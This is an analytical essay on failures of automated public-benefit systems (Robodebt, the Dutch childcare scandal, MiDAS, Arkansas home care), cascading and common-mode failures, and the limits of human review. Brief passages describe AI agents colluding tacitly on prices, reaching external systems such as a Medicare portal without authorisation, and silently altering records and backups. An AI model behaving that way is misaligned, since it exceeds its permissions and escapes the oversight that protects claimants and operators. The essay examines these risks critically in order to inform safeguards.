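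Two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion, and he agreed that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government settled the second case by accepting a court declaration to the same effect. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning and almost three years after the press reports.

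The Australian government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, from the office of the Prime Minister of Australia, counts more than 500,000 victims. Nobody knows what share of the debts were wrong, because that would require knowing each person's true income in every fortnight. Some people did owe money, but income averages alone were not a legal basis for demanding it.

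Compensation is still under way. The first settlement, which the government paid in 2022, was worth roughly the interest people could have earned on the money they had paid (Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*). After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the victims' lawyers won a further A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which would mean an average of A$3,800 each. The law firm handling the settlement expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*). Money cannot repair the worst of the harm, which includes at least three suicides that the inquiry linked to the scheme (TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*).

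### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model only to select files for checking, and officials then accused parents of fraud. Press accounts often blame an algorithm for the accusations. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, for example, write that a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families.

The model scored applications for childcare and housing benefit every month from April 2013 to November 2019. According to a government document published by the upper house of parliament, the Eerste Kamer (2024), the model did not automatically decide who was entitled to benefits. Staff chose the indicators, such as the number of children, and the model learned how to weight them from old files in which officials had made large corrections. The applications with the highest scores went to a clerk, who decided them by hand. According to a description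 in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications service, the clerk didn't know why the system had selected a file. Parents had to wait for their money until the clerk had finished.

From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Combined with other indicators, a foreign nationality made a check more likely. The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged this unlawful and discriminatory. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) sets out fines totalling €2.75 million for this and two other uses of nationality data.

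Official figures cover 26,054 childcare cases that the model selected, involving 20,022 people. Clerks stopped the benefit in 39% of these cases, reduced it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and increased it in 7%, according to a table in Officiële bekendmakingen. So in at least 37% of cases, the model flagged an overpayment that clerks couldn't find. The model may also have been wrong in some of the other 63%, because many officials in this scandal treated parents unjustly and some of the clerks' decisions may have been wrong.

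Much of the injustice came from investigations that people ran. Fraud teams investigated a nursery or childminding agency and then reassessed the parents who used it, as Uitvoering Herstel Toeslagen's *Aanvullende Analyse CAF zaken* (2020) describes. Officials could demand a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake. The model's risk scores also reached a team that helped start such investigations (Officiële bekendmakingen), but switching the model off in 2013 would not have prevented the scandal.

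Some of the institutions that should have protected parents made things worse. A parliamentary inquiry found that the government had acted illegally towards tens of thousands of parents, and that members of parliament and the press had whipped up fear of fraud (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). The head of the data-protection authority accused the country's highest administrative court of discrimination for upholding rulings against victims (Dutch News, *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal*, 2021).

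The use of nationality was discovered partly by luck. In late 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official had a spreadsheet listing parents' second nationalities. When the data-protection authority asked about this in 2017, the tax office denied using such information to select people for checks, according to NL Times. Journalists at RTL Nieuws and Trouw then pursued the story. The tax office removed nationality from the model nearly two years after the agency's discovery, and last used the model a year after that.

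The Netherlands has since paid far more per victim than Australia. By the end of 2025, officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for redress, according to a letter to the Dutch parliament. Each parent they recognized as a victim received at least €30,000. Payments averaged about €40,400 and totaled more than €1.7 billion (Eerste Kamer (2026)), which implies roughly 42,000 parents. Some parents had losses greater than the standard payment, and by June 2026 parents had filed more than 20,000 claims for additional damage (Officiële bekendmakingen).

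The effects on families are harder to establish. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh add that the state took more than 2,000 children into care. A statistical study found that affected families were often subject to child-protection measures, but found no evidence that the scandal had caused additional ones (Officiële bekendmakingen). The study could include only victims whose files officials had fully assessed, so it doesn't rule out such harm.

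### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than the Dutch tax office by using a computer system, MiDAS, to find people guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing their cases. Local television station FOX 17 reported that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars (*FOX 17's New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings (2016)*).

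One rule used by Michigan's unemployment agency resembled the one behind Robodebt. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked in January and honestly claimed benefits in March could seem to have hidden wages. The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed this use of averages. In a partial review of cases, averaging accounted for 72% of the fraud findings that the agency reversed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, just as Australia was starting Robodebt.

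The best-known error rate for MiDAS is 93%, which comes from a first review of some of the computer's findings (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). The completed review gives a lower figure, but still an astonishing one. It covered findings from October 2013 to August 2015 against which nobody had appealed:

- **Computer alone.** The agency reversed 85% of 40,195 findings.
- **Computer, then an investigator.** The agency reversed 44% of 22,589 findings.

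That makes about 44,000 false findings of fraud in total. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

MiDAS made only about 60 fraud findings a day on its own, but 85% of them were wrong, which added up to some 34,000 wrongful findings over 22 months.

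The review also shows that an agency can learn little from complaints. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Of the findings that nobody appealed, 70% were false, so the agency would have missed nearly all of its mistakes if it had taken silence as agreement.

Local reporters began publicising the problem around the spring of 2015, and the automatic findings ended within months. Repairing the harm took longer. A state audit followed in 2016, a member of Congress demanded a full review, and the agency completed one in August 2017, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Bridge Michigan later reported that the state had reached a settlement in 2022 and was still preparing a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, which remained in use but could no longer decide fraud cases alone.

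### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own assessments to set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Under a new rule that year, an algorithm sorted people into groups, and each person's group determined their hours.

By July of that year, two people had sued the state in federal court. One of them, Bradley Ledgerwood, has cerebral palsy. The judge, D. P. Marshall, noted that officials had reduced both plaintiffs' care. In a later suit in state court, people with severe physical disabilities said the change had cut their hours of care by an average of 43%. A cut of that size would reduce eight hours of help a day to about four and a half.

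In November 2017 Arkansas's supreme court upheld a temporary order against reducing the plaintiffs' hours. It agreed that the harm would be irreparable and ruled that the plaintiffs didn't have to go through the department's own appeals first (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). They could therefore challenge the rule itself, whereas a successful appeal might have restored only one person's hours. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that some patients had suffered preventable medical complications by the time the courts ordered a halt.

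There is no reliable count of the people Arkansas wronged. An error rate would be hard to define because two good nurses could disagree about whether a person needs six hours of help or seven, whereas the student in the Robodebt example either earned A$1,000 in a fortnight or didn't. A court can restore someone's hours for the future, but it can't make up for the months they already spent without help to wash or get out of bed.

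### Comparing the corrections

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Arkansas home care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Averaged income | Learning model selected files, officials decided | Automatic fraud findings, some from averaged wages | Algorithm assigned people to groups with set hours |
| Scale | 381,000 people refunded | About 42,000 parents compensated | About 44,000 findings reversed | Unknown |
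| Error rate | Unknown | Unknown | 85% for the computer alone | Unknown |
| First warning to stop | 5 years | Nearly 2 years for nationality, 3 for the model | Months after press reports, 22 months after launch | More than a year |
| Who forced it | Recipients who sued | A childminding agency, journalists, regulators and parliament | Journalists and the federal government | Disabled people who sued |

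These cases offer supporters of automation some reassurance. The authorities stopped all four practices, none of which was too complicated or deeply embedded to switch off, and each failure stayed within one area of government. In Australia, a minister ended the use of averages with an announcement. Computer records also let Michigan review more than 60,000 findings, which would have been much harder if hundreds of clerks had made them without recording their reasons. These outcomes support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that ordinary institutions can deal with harmful technology.

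But the delay is a serious problem for that argument. An agency that needs five years to act on a legal warning can wrong hundreds of thousands of people. The bodies meant to protect them did little: the Australian ombudsman relied on officials who deceived him, the tribunal's decisions had no effect beyond each case, and a Dutch court sided with the tax office. People outside government had to force it to act, and they needed journalists willing to listen, lawyers they could afford and judges independent of the ministry.

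Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of influence as governments come to need them less. The four cases can't show whether that is right, because they all began between 2013 and 2016, in democracies that still depended on workers and taxpayers. But the cases do show that a fault can last for years even when people understand it. Robodebt continued because ministers and officials wanted the savings and some of them hid the problem. Sahoo worries about keeping experts who can find mistakes, but somebody also needs the power to make the agency stop.

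The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, that the government consider creating a body to audit them, and that officials have a legal duty to help the ombudsman. These reforms would make a repeat of Robodebt less likely, since people outside the government could have spotted the flaw if the rule had been published. Publication would help less with a machine-learning model, because the flaw may lie in the model's weights rather than in a rule that a lawyer could read.

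None of the four cases involved a language model or an AI agent, and by late 2026 no court or official inquiry appears to have documented a comparable failure of one in public benefits. It is too early to find this reassuring, because official findings can take years. Michigan published its first review of MiDAS findings more than three years after the system began, and Australia's royal commission reported eight years after Cabinet approved Robodebt. On a similar timetable, the public would learn between 2029 and 2034 of a serious fault in an agent launched in 2026.

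### The failures nobody has found

All four failures are in the record because someone discovered them, so the fact that they all stopped does not show how often institutions catch such failures. The record would contain corrected failures whether institutions caught nine in ten or one in ten. It also overrepresents slow corrections, because a fault that an agency fixes within a week rarely leads to a royal commission. The long delays in these cases are therefore not a good estimate of how long correction usually takes.

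Some mistakes are also much easier to notice than others. People who know they owe nothing are alarmed by a demand for thousands of dollars, but someone who receives slightly too little each month, or never hears that they qualify, may not suspect a mistake. Dutch clerks who checked the childcare cases selected by the model found that 7% of the benefits should have been higher. Presumably, some families the model didn't select were also underpaid and had no reason to contact the press.

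Governments could better estimate how often automated decisions are wrong by checking random decisions from systems that nobody has complained about. Michigan's review came close to this for one system. It included people who had never appealed, and most of the findings against them were false.

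## Whether failures spread between linked systems

The benefit scandals in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Arkansas ruined lives, but hospitals stayed open and the electricity stayed on. A fault could become systemic if it spreads too fast for anyone to stop, if each failure causes more failures, or if many organisations rely on the same faulty part.

### Accidents nobody has time to stop

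After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he blamed a combination of complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each step leads quickly to the next in a fixed order, with little slack, so operators can't pause the process while they work out what is wrong. In a system with both, small faults combine unexpectedly, and the damage spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they result from the system's design.

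Complexity is much less dangerous without tight coupling. A university is complex, but a mistake in the exam timetable can wait a few days to be fixed. Tight coupling is also less dangerous in a simpler system such as a dam, because its operators have a fairly good idea of how it might fail.

Perrow's critics pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where crews have run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with few serious accidents. Those crews train constantly, and junior members can stop an operation if they see something wrong. Perrow was therefore probably too pessimistic. But this kind of safety needs experienced people with time to spare, and governments often automate to employ fewer of them.

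A rent-support office is complex but loosely coupled, so if its software breaks down on Tuesday, clerks can still make the payments on Thursday. Suppose the office gives its work to an AI agent that stops a payment as soon as the tax office reports a higher income. The landlord's software sends an eviction notice when the rent doesn't arrive, and the bank's software lowers the tenant's credit limit in response to the notice. Each connection saves a few days, but the tenant loses the time she could have used to phone someone and explain that her employer never paid her the reported income.

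### The flash crash

Financial markets are both complex and tightly coupled. On 6 May 2010, American share indices that had already fallen by more than 4% dropped a further 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. (The SEC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American stock markets. It investigated the crash with the CFTC, which regulates futures.)

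Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the official account of how the crash began. At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greece's debts, a large trader started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The press identified the trader as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

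Selling in proportion to volume makes sense when high volume means plenty of buyers. That afternoon, volume rose although few investors wanted to keep the contracts, because high-frequency trading firms were buying them and selling them to one another moments later. Investigators compared this to passing a hot potato. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the program's own sales raised the volume, and the higher volume made it sell faster. It sold about $4.1 billion worth of contracts in 20 minutes, while the same trader had once taken more than five hours to sell as many.

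The index figures below come from preliminary slides by the SEC (2010), and all times are Eastern.

| Time | Event | S&P 500 compared with the previous day's close |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Shares are falling | −1.78% |
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell | |
| 2:40 | Buyers are scarce | −4.35% |
| 2:41–2:44 | E-Mini futures fall by about 3% | |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds | |
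| 2:45–2:47 | The index reaches its low | −8.58% |
| 3:00 | Shares are recovering | −4.90% |
| 4:00 | The market closes | −3.30% |

The trouble reached the stock market because traders profit from price differences between futures and the underlying shares. When futures became cheap, these traders bought them and sold shares. CFTC commissioner Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that disruption was widespread within minutes. Many firms' systems stopped trading, and some shares sold for a penny because the only offers left were placeholder prices that dealers never expected anyone to accept. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

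An automatic pause in trading helped to end the fall. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, said the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second in the final plunge, on the sale of 1,100 contracts. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010) says the pause gave buyers time to return. The company has an interest in saying so, but futures did begin to recover straight afterwards. The pause didn't protect the stock market, where many shares kept falling for several more minutes.

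Chilton saw no single culprit. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Whatever its exact causes, the crash didn't require AI. The selling program followed a simple rule, as its user had instructed. The pause was an equally simple rule, and it worked by adding a little slack to a system that had none, much faster than a person could have.

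### When each failure causes others

Suppose that every system that fails brings down *R* others on average. The first failure causes *R* more, those cause *R* × *R* more, and so on. For any *R* below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

If *R* is 0.5, one failure leads to an expected total of 2 failures, including the first. At 0.9 the expected total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1, each failure causes one more on average, and the expected total is infinite.

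*R* depends on how many links each system has and how often a failure crosses them. If ten systems depend on each service, and each has a 9% chance of failing when that service does, *R* is 0.9 and the expected total is 10. If engineers then connect an eleventh system to each service, with the same 9% chance of failure, *R* rises to 0.99 and the expected total to 100. A manager who approves one of these connections would see only one more useful link. If better isolation instead halves the chance of a failure crossing each of the original ten links, the expected total falls from 10 to about 1.8.

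The formula assumes that *R* stays constant, that nobody repairs or disconnects anything, and that there are always more systems left to fail. A country has a limited number of systems, and engineers can isolate the damaged ones, both of which make a real cascade smaller. But on an overloaded electricity grid, each line that fails pushes more current onto the remaining lines, so *R* can rise as the cascade continues.

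Cascades also vary widely in size. In the example with ten links, the average total is 10, but 39% of initial failures bring down nothing else. Officials who have seen only small incidents might conclude that their systems are well isolated, when the average depends mostly on a few large cascades that haven't happened yet. Without a reliable estimate of *R* for a country's public services, the formula can show why extra links matter but can't predict how far a failure would spread.

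The selling program in the flash crash created a similar feedback. It sold nine contracts for every 100 traded in the previous minute. If each contract it sold led to about 11 contracts of trading, including its own sale, the program would sell roughly one more in the next minute, so *R* would be close to 1. Hot-potato trading pushed volume towards that level, but the feedback was limited because the program stopped at 75,000 contracts.

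Electricity grids can produce much larger physical cascades. In August 2003 a software fault disabled the alarms at a power company in Ohio, and for more than an hour its operators didn't realise that lines were failing. The cascade cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most had power again within two days.

### Many users of one part

Systems can also fail together because they share a component, such as the same model, even if no failure passes from one to another. This is called a common-mode failure.

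Suppose ten agencies each have a 1% chance of a breakdown on a given day. If their breakdowns are independent, the probability that all ten break down on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten use the same model, and every breakdown comes from a failure of that model that affects them all at once, the probability is 1%.

The agencies average one breakdown every ten days either way. But when one agency fails alone, the other nine can lend it staff or take over urgent cases, which they can't do when all ten fail at once.

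Real agencies are somewhere in between, but even a small shared cause makes it much more likely that they all fail together. If the shared model causes only a tenth of each agency's breakdowns, all ten will fail together on about 0.1% of days, or once in nearly three years. A shared cause can also lie outside the software, as when surges of AI-assisted applications reach many offices at once.

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg, who also worked on the bail study, and Manish Raghavan used a mathematical model of two employers choosing from the same applicants. Each employer may do better by using the more accurate algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, they make the same mistakes about the same people. Even if the algorithm never breaks down, together they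 may hire worse staff than if they had used less accurate but independent judgments.

Using different suppliers may do less to prevent shared errors than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to share errors even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure comes from test questions rather than benefit claims, so it doesn't carry over to government, but an agency that switches suppliers shouldn't assume that its mistakes are now independent of a neighbouring agency's.

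### The CrowdStrike outage

The clearest recent example of a shared component failing involved no AI decision. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike updated the software that watches for attacks on its customers' computers, and the update made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. About 8.5 million devices failed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers that hospitals and airlines needed (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*). The company withdrew the update after only 78 minutes (Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*).

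CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. One part of the software was written to use 21 values, but another supplied only 20. Testers missed the mismatch because their test files accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never had to read it. The July update required the program to check that value. The program then tried to read a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's products use AI to detect attacks, but the company says the faulty file was separate from those models.

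CrowdStrike's program for checking such files before release also assumed that there would be 21 inputs, so it approved the dangerous file. A government could make a similar mistake by having an AI model check the decisions of a second copy of itself, or of another model that shares its assumptions.

The company has since begun to release such updates in stages, so that a bad one should crash a small group of machines before it reaches the rest. It also lets customers decide when to accept them. Either of these ordinary engineering precautions could have made the outage much smaller, and an agency could apply them to a new version of an AI model. But suppliers often install security updates everywhere at once because attackers may already be exploiting the weakness being fixed.

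### AI systems that react to one another

A power grid run by AI agents might combine the speed of a financial market with physical danger. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a paper from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, describes a hypothetical grid in which agents manage household appliances, trade electricity for groups of homes, forecast demand and coordinate the lines between countries.

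In one example of herding, a favourable forecast leads several trading agents to buy electricity. The price rises slightly, so agents that follow price trends buy too. The trade press reports the rise, and agents that read the news buy again. The price no longer reflects the cost of generating electricity, and it collapses when a power station fails or traders take their profits.

Tacit collusion could instead keep prices high, as if the companies had agreed to fix them. Suppose one company's agent tries a small price increase, and a competitor's agent learns that it earns more by matching the increase than by undercutting it. The first agent then learns that raising prices is profitable. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation of competing car-charging companies in which an index of tacit collusion ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, which they call moderate.

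Testing each agent separately isn't enough. An agent that buys when prices rise may be safe alone, because herding appears only when many agents act together. Mixing in agents that bet against the trend could calm the market, but other agents might learn to start false trends and profit from the agents that follow them.

Darius and colleagues analyze a scenario rather than observed events, and they describe their work as exploratory. They assume that AI agents help run parts of the grid where human operators are in charge today. They also acknowledge that mature trading agents wouldn't blindly follow prices forever. Their account of how prices could spiral is plausible, since market prices have spiraled before. The step from a price collapse to a blackout is less well supported, because a grid's protective relays respond to its physical condition regardless of the price of electricity.

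In their other scenario, which concerns welfare, agents acting for public authorities and for citizens share their assessments of people. An early mistake about someone passes from agent to agent until it works like a social score that nobody designed. In the rent case, the false record of the woman's income might lead one agent to label her dishonest, and agents at the housing office and the bank might then treat her as dishonest too. Each copy would make the mistake harder to correct, but this alone wouldn't disable either institution.

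AI agents may also create links that nobody planned. In 2026, agents reached external computer systems without authorisation several times, including a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Engineers who estimate *R* from a diagram of approved connections may therefore underestimate it. These incidents are not evidence that a cascade would follow, because reaching a system is very different from disabling it.

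CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives operators of physical infrastructure joint advice from nine agencies in seven countries. (CISA is the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, and operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as a dam or a water treatment plant.) The agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also warn that using AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly.

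They recommend that operators send data out to the AI system instead of giving it a permanent route into the control network. They also want people involved when AI actively controls equipment, since problems can escalate before operators notice. If the AI performs badly, control should return to conventional automation or to people. Each measure would make it harder for a fault to spread from one system to another. The advice is voluntary, but it largely matches current practice. According to CISA, operators typically use predictive models near the equipment and language models in the business offices.

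### Why every failure so far has ended

Infrastructures have recovered from every such failure so far. By 3 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, the S&P 500 was close to its 2:40 level. After the CrowdStrike outage, many computers were working again within hours, and about 99% of the affected software was back online within ten days (CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024)). That figure measures the recovery of computers, not of the services that depend on them. Delta Air Lines needed about five days to return to normal.

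On 28 November 2025, a cooling fault at a data centre stopped trading on CME, the exchange involved in the flash crash. Trading resumed the same day, although, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *What Happened When the CME Went Down* (2025), corn trading was far from normal in the first hour.

The Russian researchers Masloboev and Tsygichko (2025) are more pessimistic, arguing that even local incidents can provoke global crises. They cite the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid, but these are better evidence for the opposite view. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers, and engineers restored it within roughly six hours by operating switches by hand at the substations.

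A long record of recovery can show that unrecoverable failures are uncommon, but not that they are impossible. If 3% of major failures were unrecoverable, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 100 recoveries in a row. Past recoveries also depended on people who could work without the failed system, as the Ukrainian engineers did. If fallback capacity shrinks as automation spreads, past recoveries become a less reliable guide to future ones.

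A long outage becomes unrecoverable when it destroys what people need to end it, or when they run out of supplies before they finish the repairs. Suppose hospitals have fuel for three days and engineers need five days to restart the grid. The hospitals can keep running if tankers bring more fuel, but the fuel depot's pumps need electricity too. Grid operators prepare for this circular dependence by keeping some power stations that can start without outside electricity. An operator that relied on an AI service to plan the restart would face the same problem again if the service's data centre had no power.

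Lost records can be harder to replace than lost power. In September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, stopped hundreds of public services. Officials restored the services over the following weeks and months, but could not recover about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files because there was no copy elsewhere. Similarly, an agency that loses its only record of who is entitled to a pension can't recover it by replacing its computers.

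People know to stop using a system when it visibly breaks down, but an AI agent could alter records unnoticed and spoil the backups too. If nobody noticed for 180 days, a week-old backup would contain 173 days of errors. CISA advises operators to maintain a known good state they can return to. For a benefits office, that would mean keeping old copies of its records that its AI agents can't change, and enough original evidence to work out what has happened to each claimant since those copies were made.

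Even these losses would usually be limited to one country, and other countries could send equipment, money and engineers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that evidence for one step towards an existential catastrophe doesn't establish the other steps. Shared AI models could cause failures in many countries on the same day, much as CrowdStrike's update did. But if power stations, farms and skilled people were unharmed, those countries would still have the means to recover. To be existential, a software failure would have to cause lasting physical destruction across much of the world, or happen after people had lost the ability to run essential services without the software.

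## Whether human review keeps people in control

Governments usually try to keep control of automated decisions by having a person review them. In the rent case, a clerk would see the refusal before it took effect, phone the woman, learn that the restaurant never paid her, and approve the claim. Review protects her only if the clerk notices the mistake and can correct it. Reviewers also sometimes do harm by overturning correct decisions.

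### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. A parliament can therefore allow a benefits office to decide claims automatically.

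Because of the word "solely", an agency might try to avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve" on every decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes the British data-protection regulator's guidance that Article 22 still applies when a person has merely "rubberstamped" a decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to. By the same reasoning, a fraud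 score could count as the decision on a rent claim if clerks nearly always follow it, even though a clerk signs the refusal. The court didn't specify how often people would have to disagree with a score for it not to count as the decision.

The EU's AI Act, whose rules on high-risk systems don't apply yet, goes into more detail about the reviewer. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that reviewers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Reviewers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Another article requires the agency to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for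 reviewing a case.

Governments elsewhere have adopted similar rules. Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines that word precisely. Together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information.

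### Fifty-eight seconds a case

Suppose an office has 20 reviewers, each working eight hours a day, and its system makes 10,000 decisions a day. If they review every decision, the time for each is:

20 × 8 × 3,600 / 10,000 = 57.6 seconds

The figure of 58 seconds assumes that reviewers never take a break. In that time, a reviewer can read a short summary and check that the amount looks plausible, but she can't phone the restaurant's former manager or wait for a bank statement.

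A clerk who decides 20 claims a day spends 24 minutes on each. Reviewing every automated decision for that long would take 500 reviewers, as many as the clerks the system replaces. Reviewing might be quicker than deciding, since the system has already put the file together, but even at ten minutes a case the office would need 208 reviewers.

Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. He draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An agency adopts a system because it outperforms the staff at some task, and then asks the same staff to catch the system's mistakes.

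### Mistakes that no reviewer sees

To give reviewers more time, the office could let most decisions take effect automatically and send people only the doubtful ones. At 24 minutes each, 20 reviewers can read 400 files a day. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, which makes 100, and the 400 files that the system flags include 70 of them. The other 30 take effect without anyone looking. If reviewers recognise 80% of the wrong decisions they do see, they correct 56. The share of mistakes that review corrects is:

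share flagged × share recognised = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

The remaining 44 mistakes a day add up to 7,920 over 180 days, and no reviewer will have seen 5,400 of those.

The mistakes that reviewers don't see are unlikely to be a random sample of all mistakes. A system might flag a file because two records conflict or because the model's confidence is low. The woman's payroll report is complete and nothing in the records contradicts it, so the decision to refuse her looks routine and never reaches a person who might phone her. Random checks would find such cases slowly. With 30 mistakes among 9,600 unflagged decisions, checkers who read 100 files a day and looked beyond the system's records would find about one every three days.

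Reviewers can also add errors. Of the 400 flagged decisions, 330 are right, and the final number of wrong decisions depends heavily on how many of those 330 the reviewers overturn.

| Right decisions overturned | Old mistakes left | New mistakes | Total wrong per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| 10% | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| 20% | 44 | 66 | 110 |

Without review, the total would be 100. In this example, review makes the results worse if reviewers overturn more than about 17% of the right decisions they see, even though they catch four-fifths of the wrong ones.

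### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias takes two forms. People may fail to act because the system gave no warning, or they may follow advice that other evidence contradicts. Psychologists have also studied the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they would do better to follow it.

Green reviews the research and concludes that people can't reliably do what oversight policies expect. Police in London who were using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. American judges, by contrast, have tended to err by overriding algorithms too much. In several places they often rejected recommendations to release defendants, and so jailed more people than the risk scores suggested. They were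 also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

Explanations, a common remedy, have a poor record in these studies. In some experiments, people trusted wrong recommendations more when they came with an explanation. In one, the explanation had this effect even though it had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

Green's evidence shows that a right to overrule the machine isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that review can't work, because many of the experiments he cites used members of the public with no training in the decision. Following bad advice and rejecting good advice also need different remedies, so an office needs to know which mistake its staff make more often.

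Experiments in the Netherlands by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for two kinds of deference to machines, one general and one selective. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. If people generally defer more to machines than to human experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more often. It did not do so in any of the three studies, which had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants.

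The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a minority that people often stereotype negatively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It occurred whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. It didn't appear in the third study, whose participants were civil servants. That study ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination.

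These results are only partly reassuring. They show that officials didn't follow an algorithm more readily than an expert, but officials might follow both too readily. The participants also judged an imaginary case, with no other cases waiting.

*‘Just like I thought’* describes a similar pattern among Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these could catch a recommendation they know from experience is absurd. But a biased officer would also accept biased recommendations and reject fair ones, so review could remove some of the impartiality that supporters of automation hope for.

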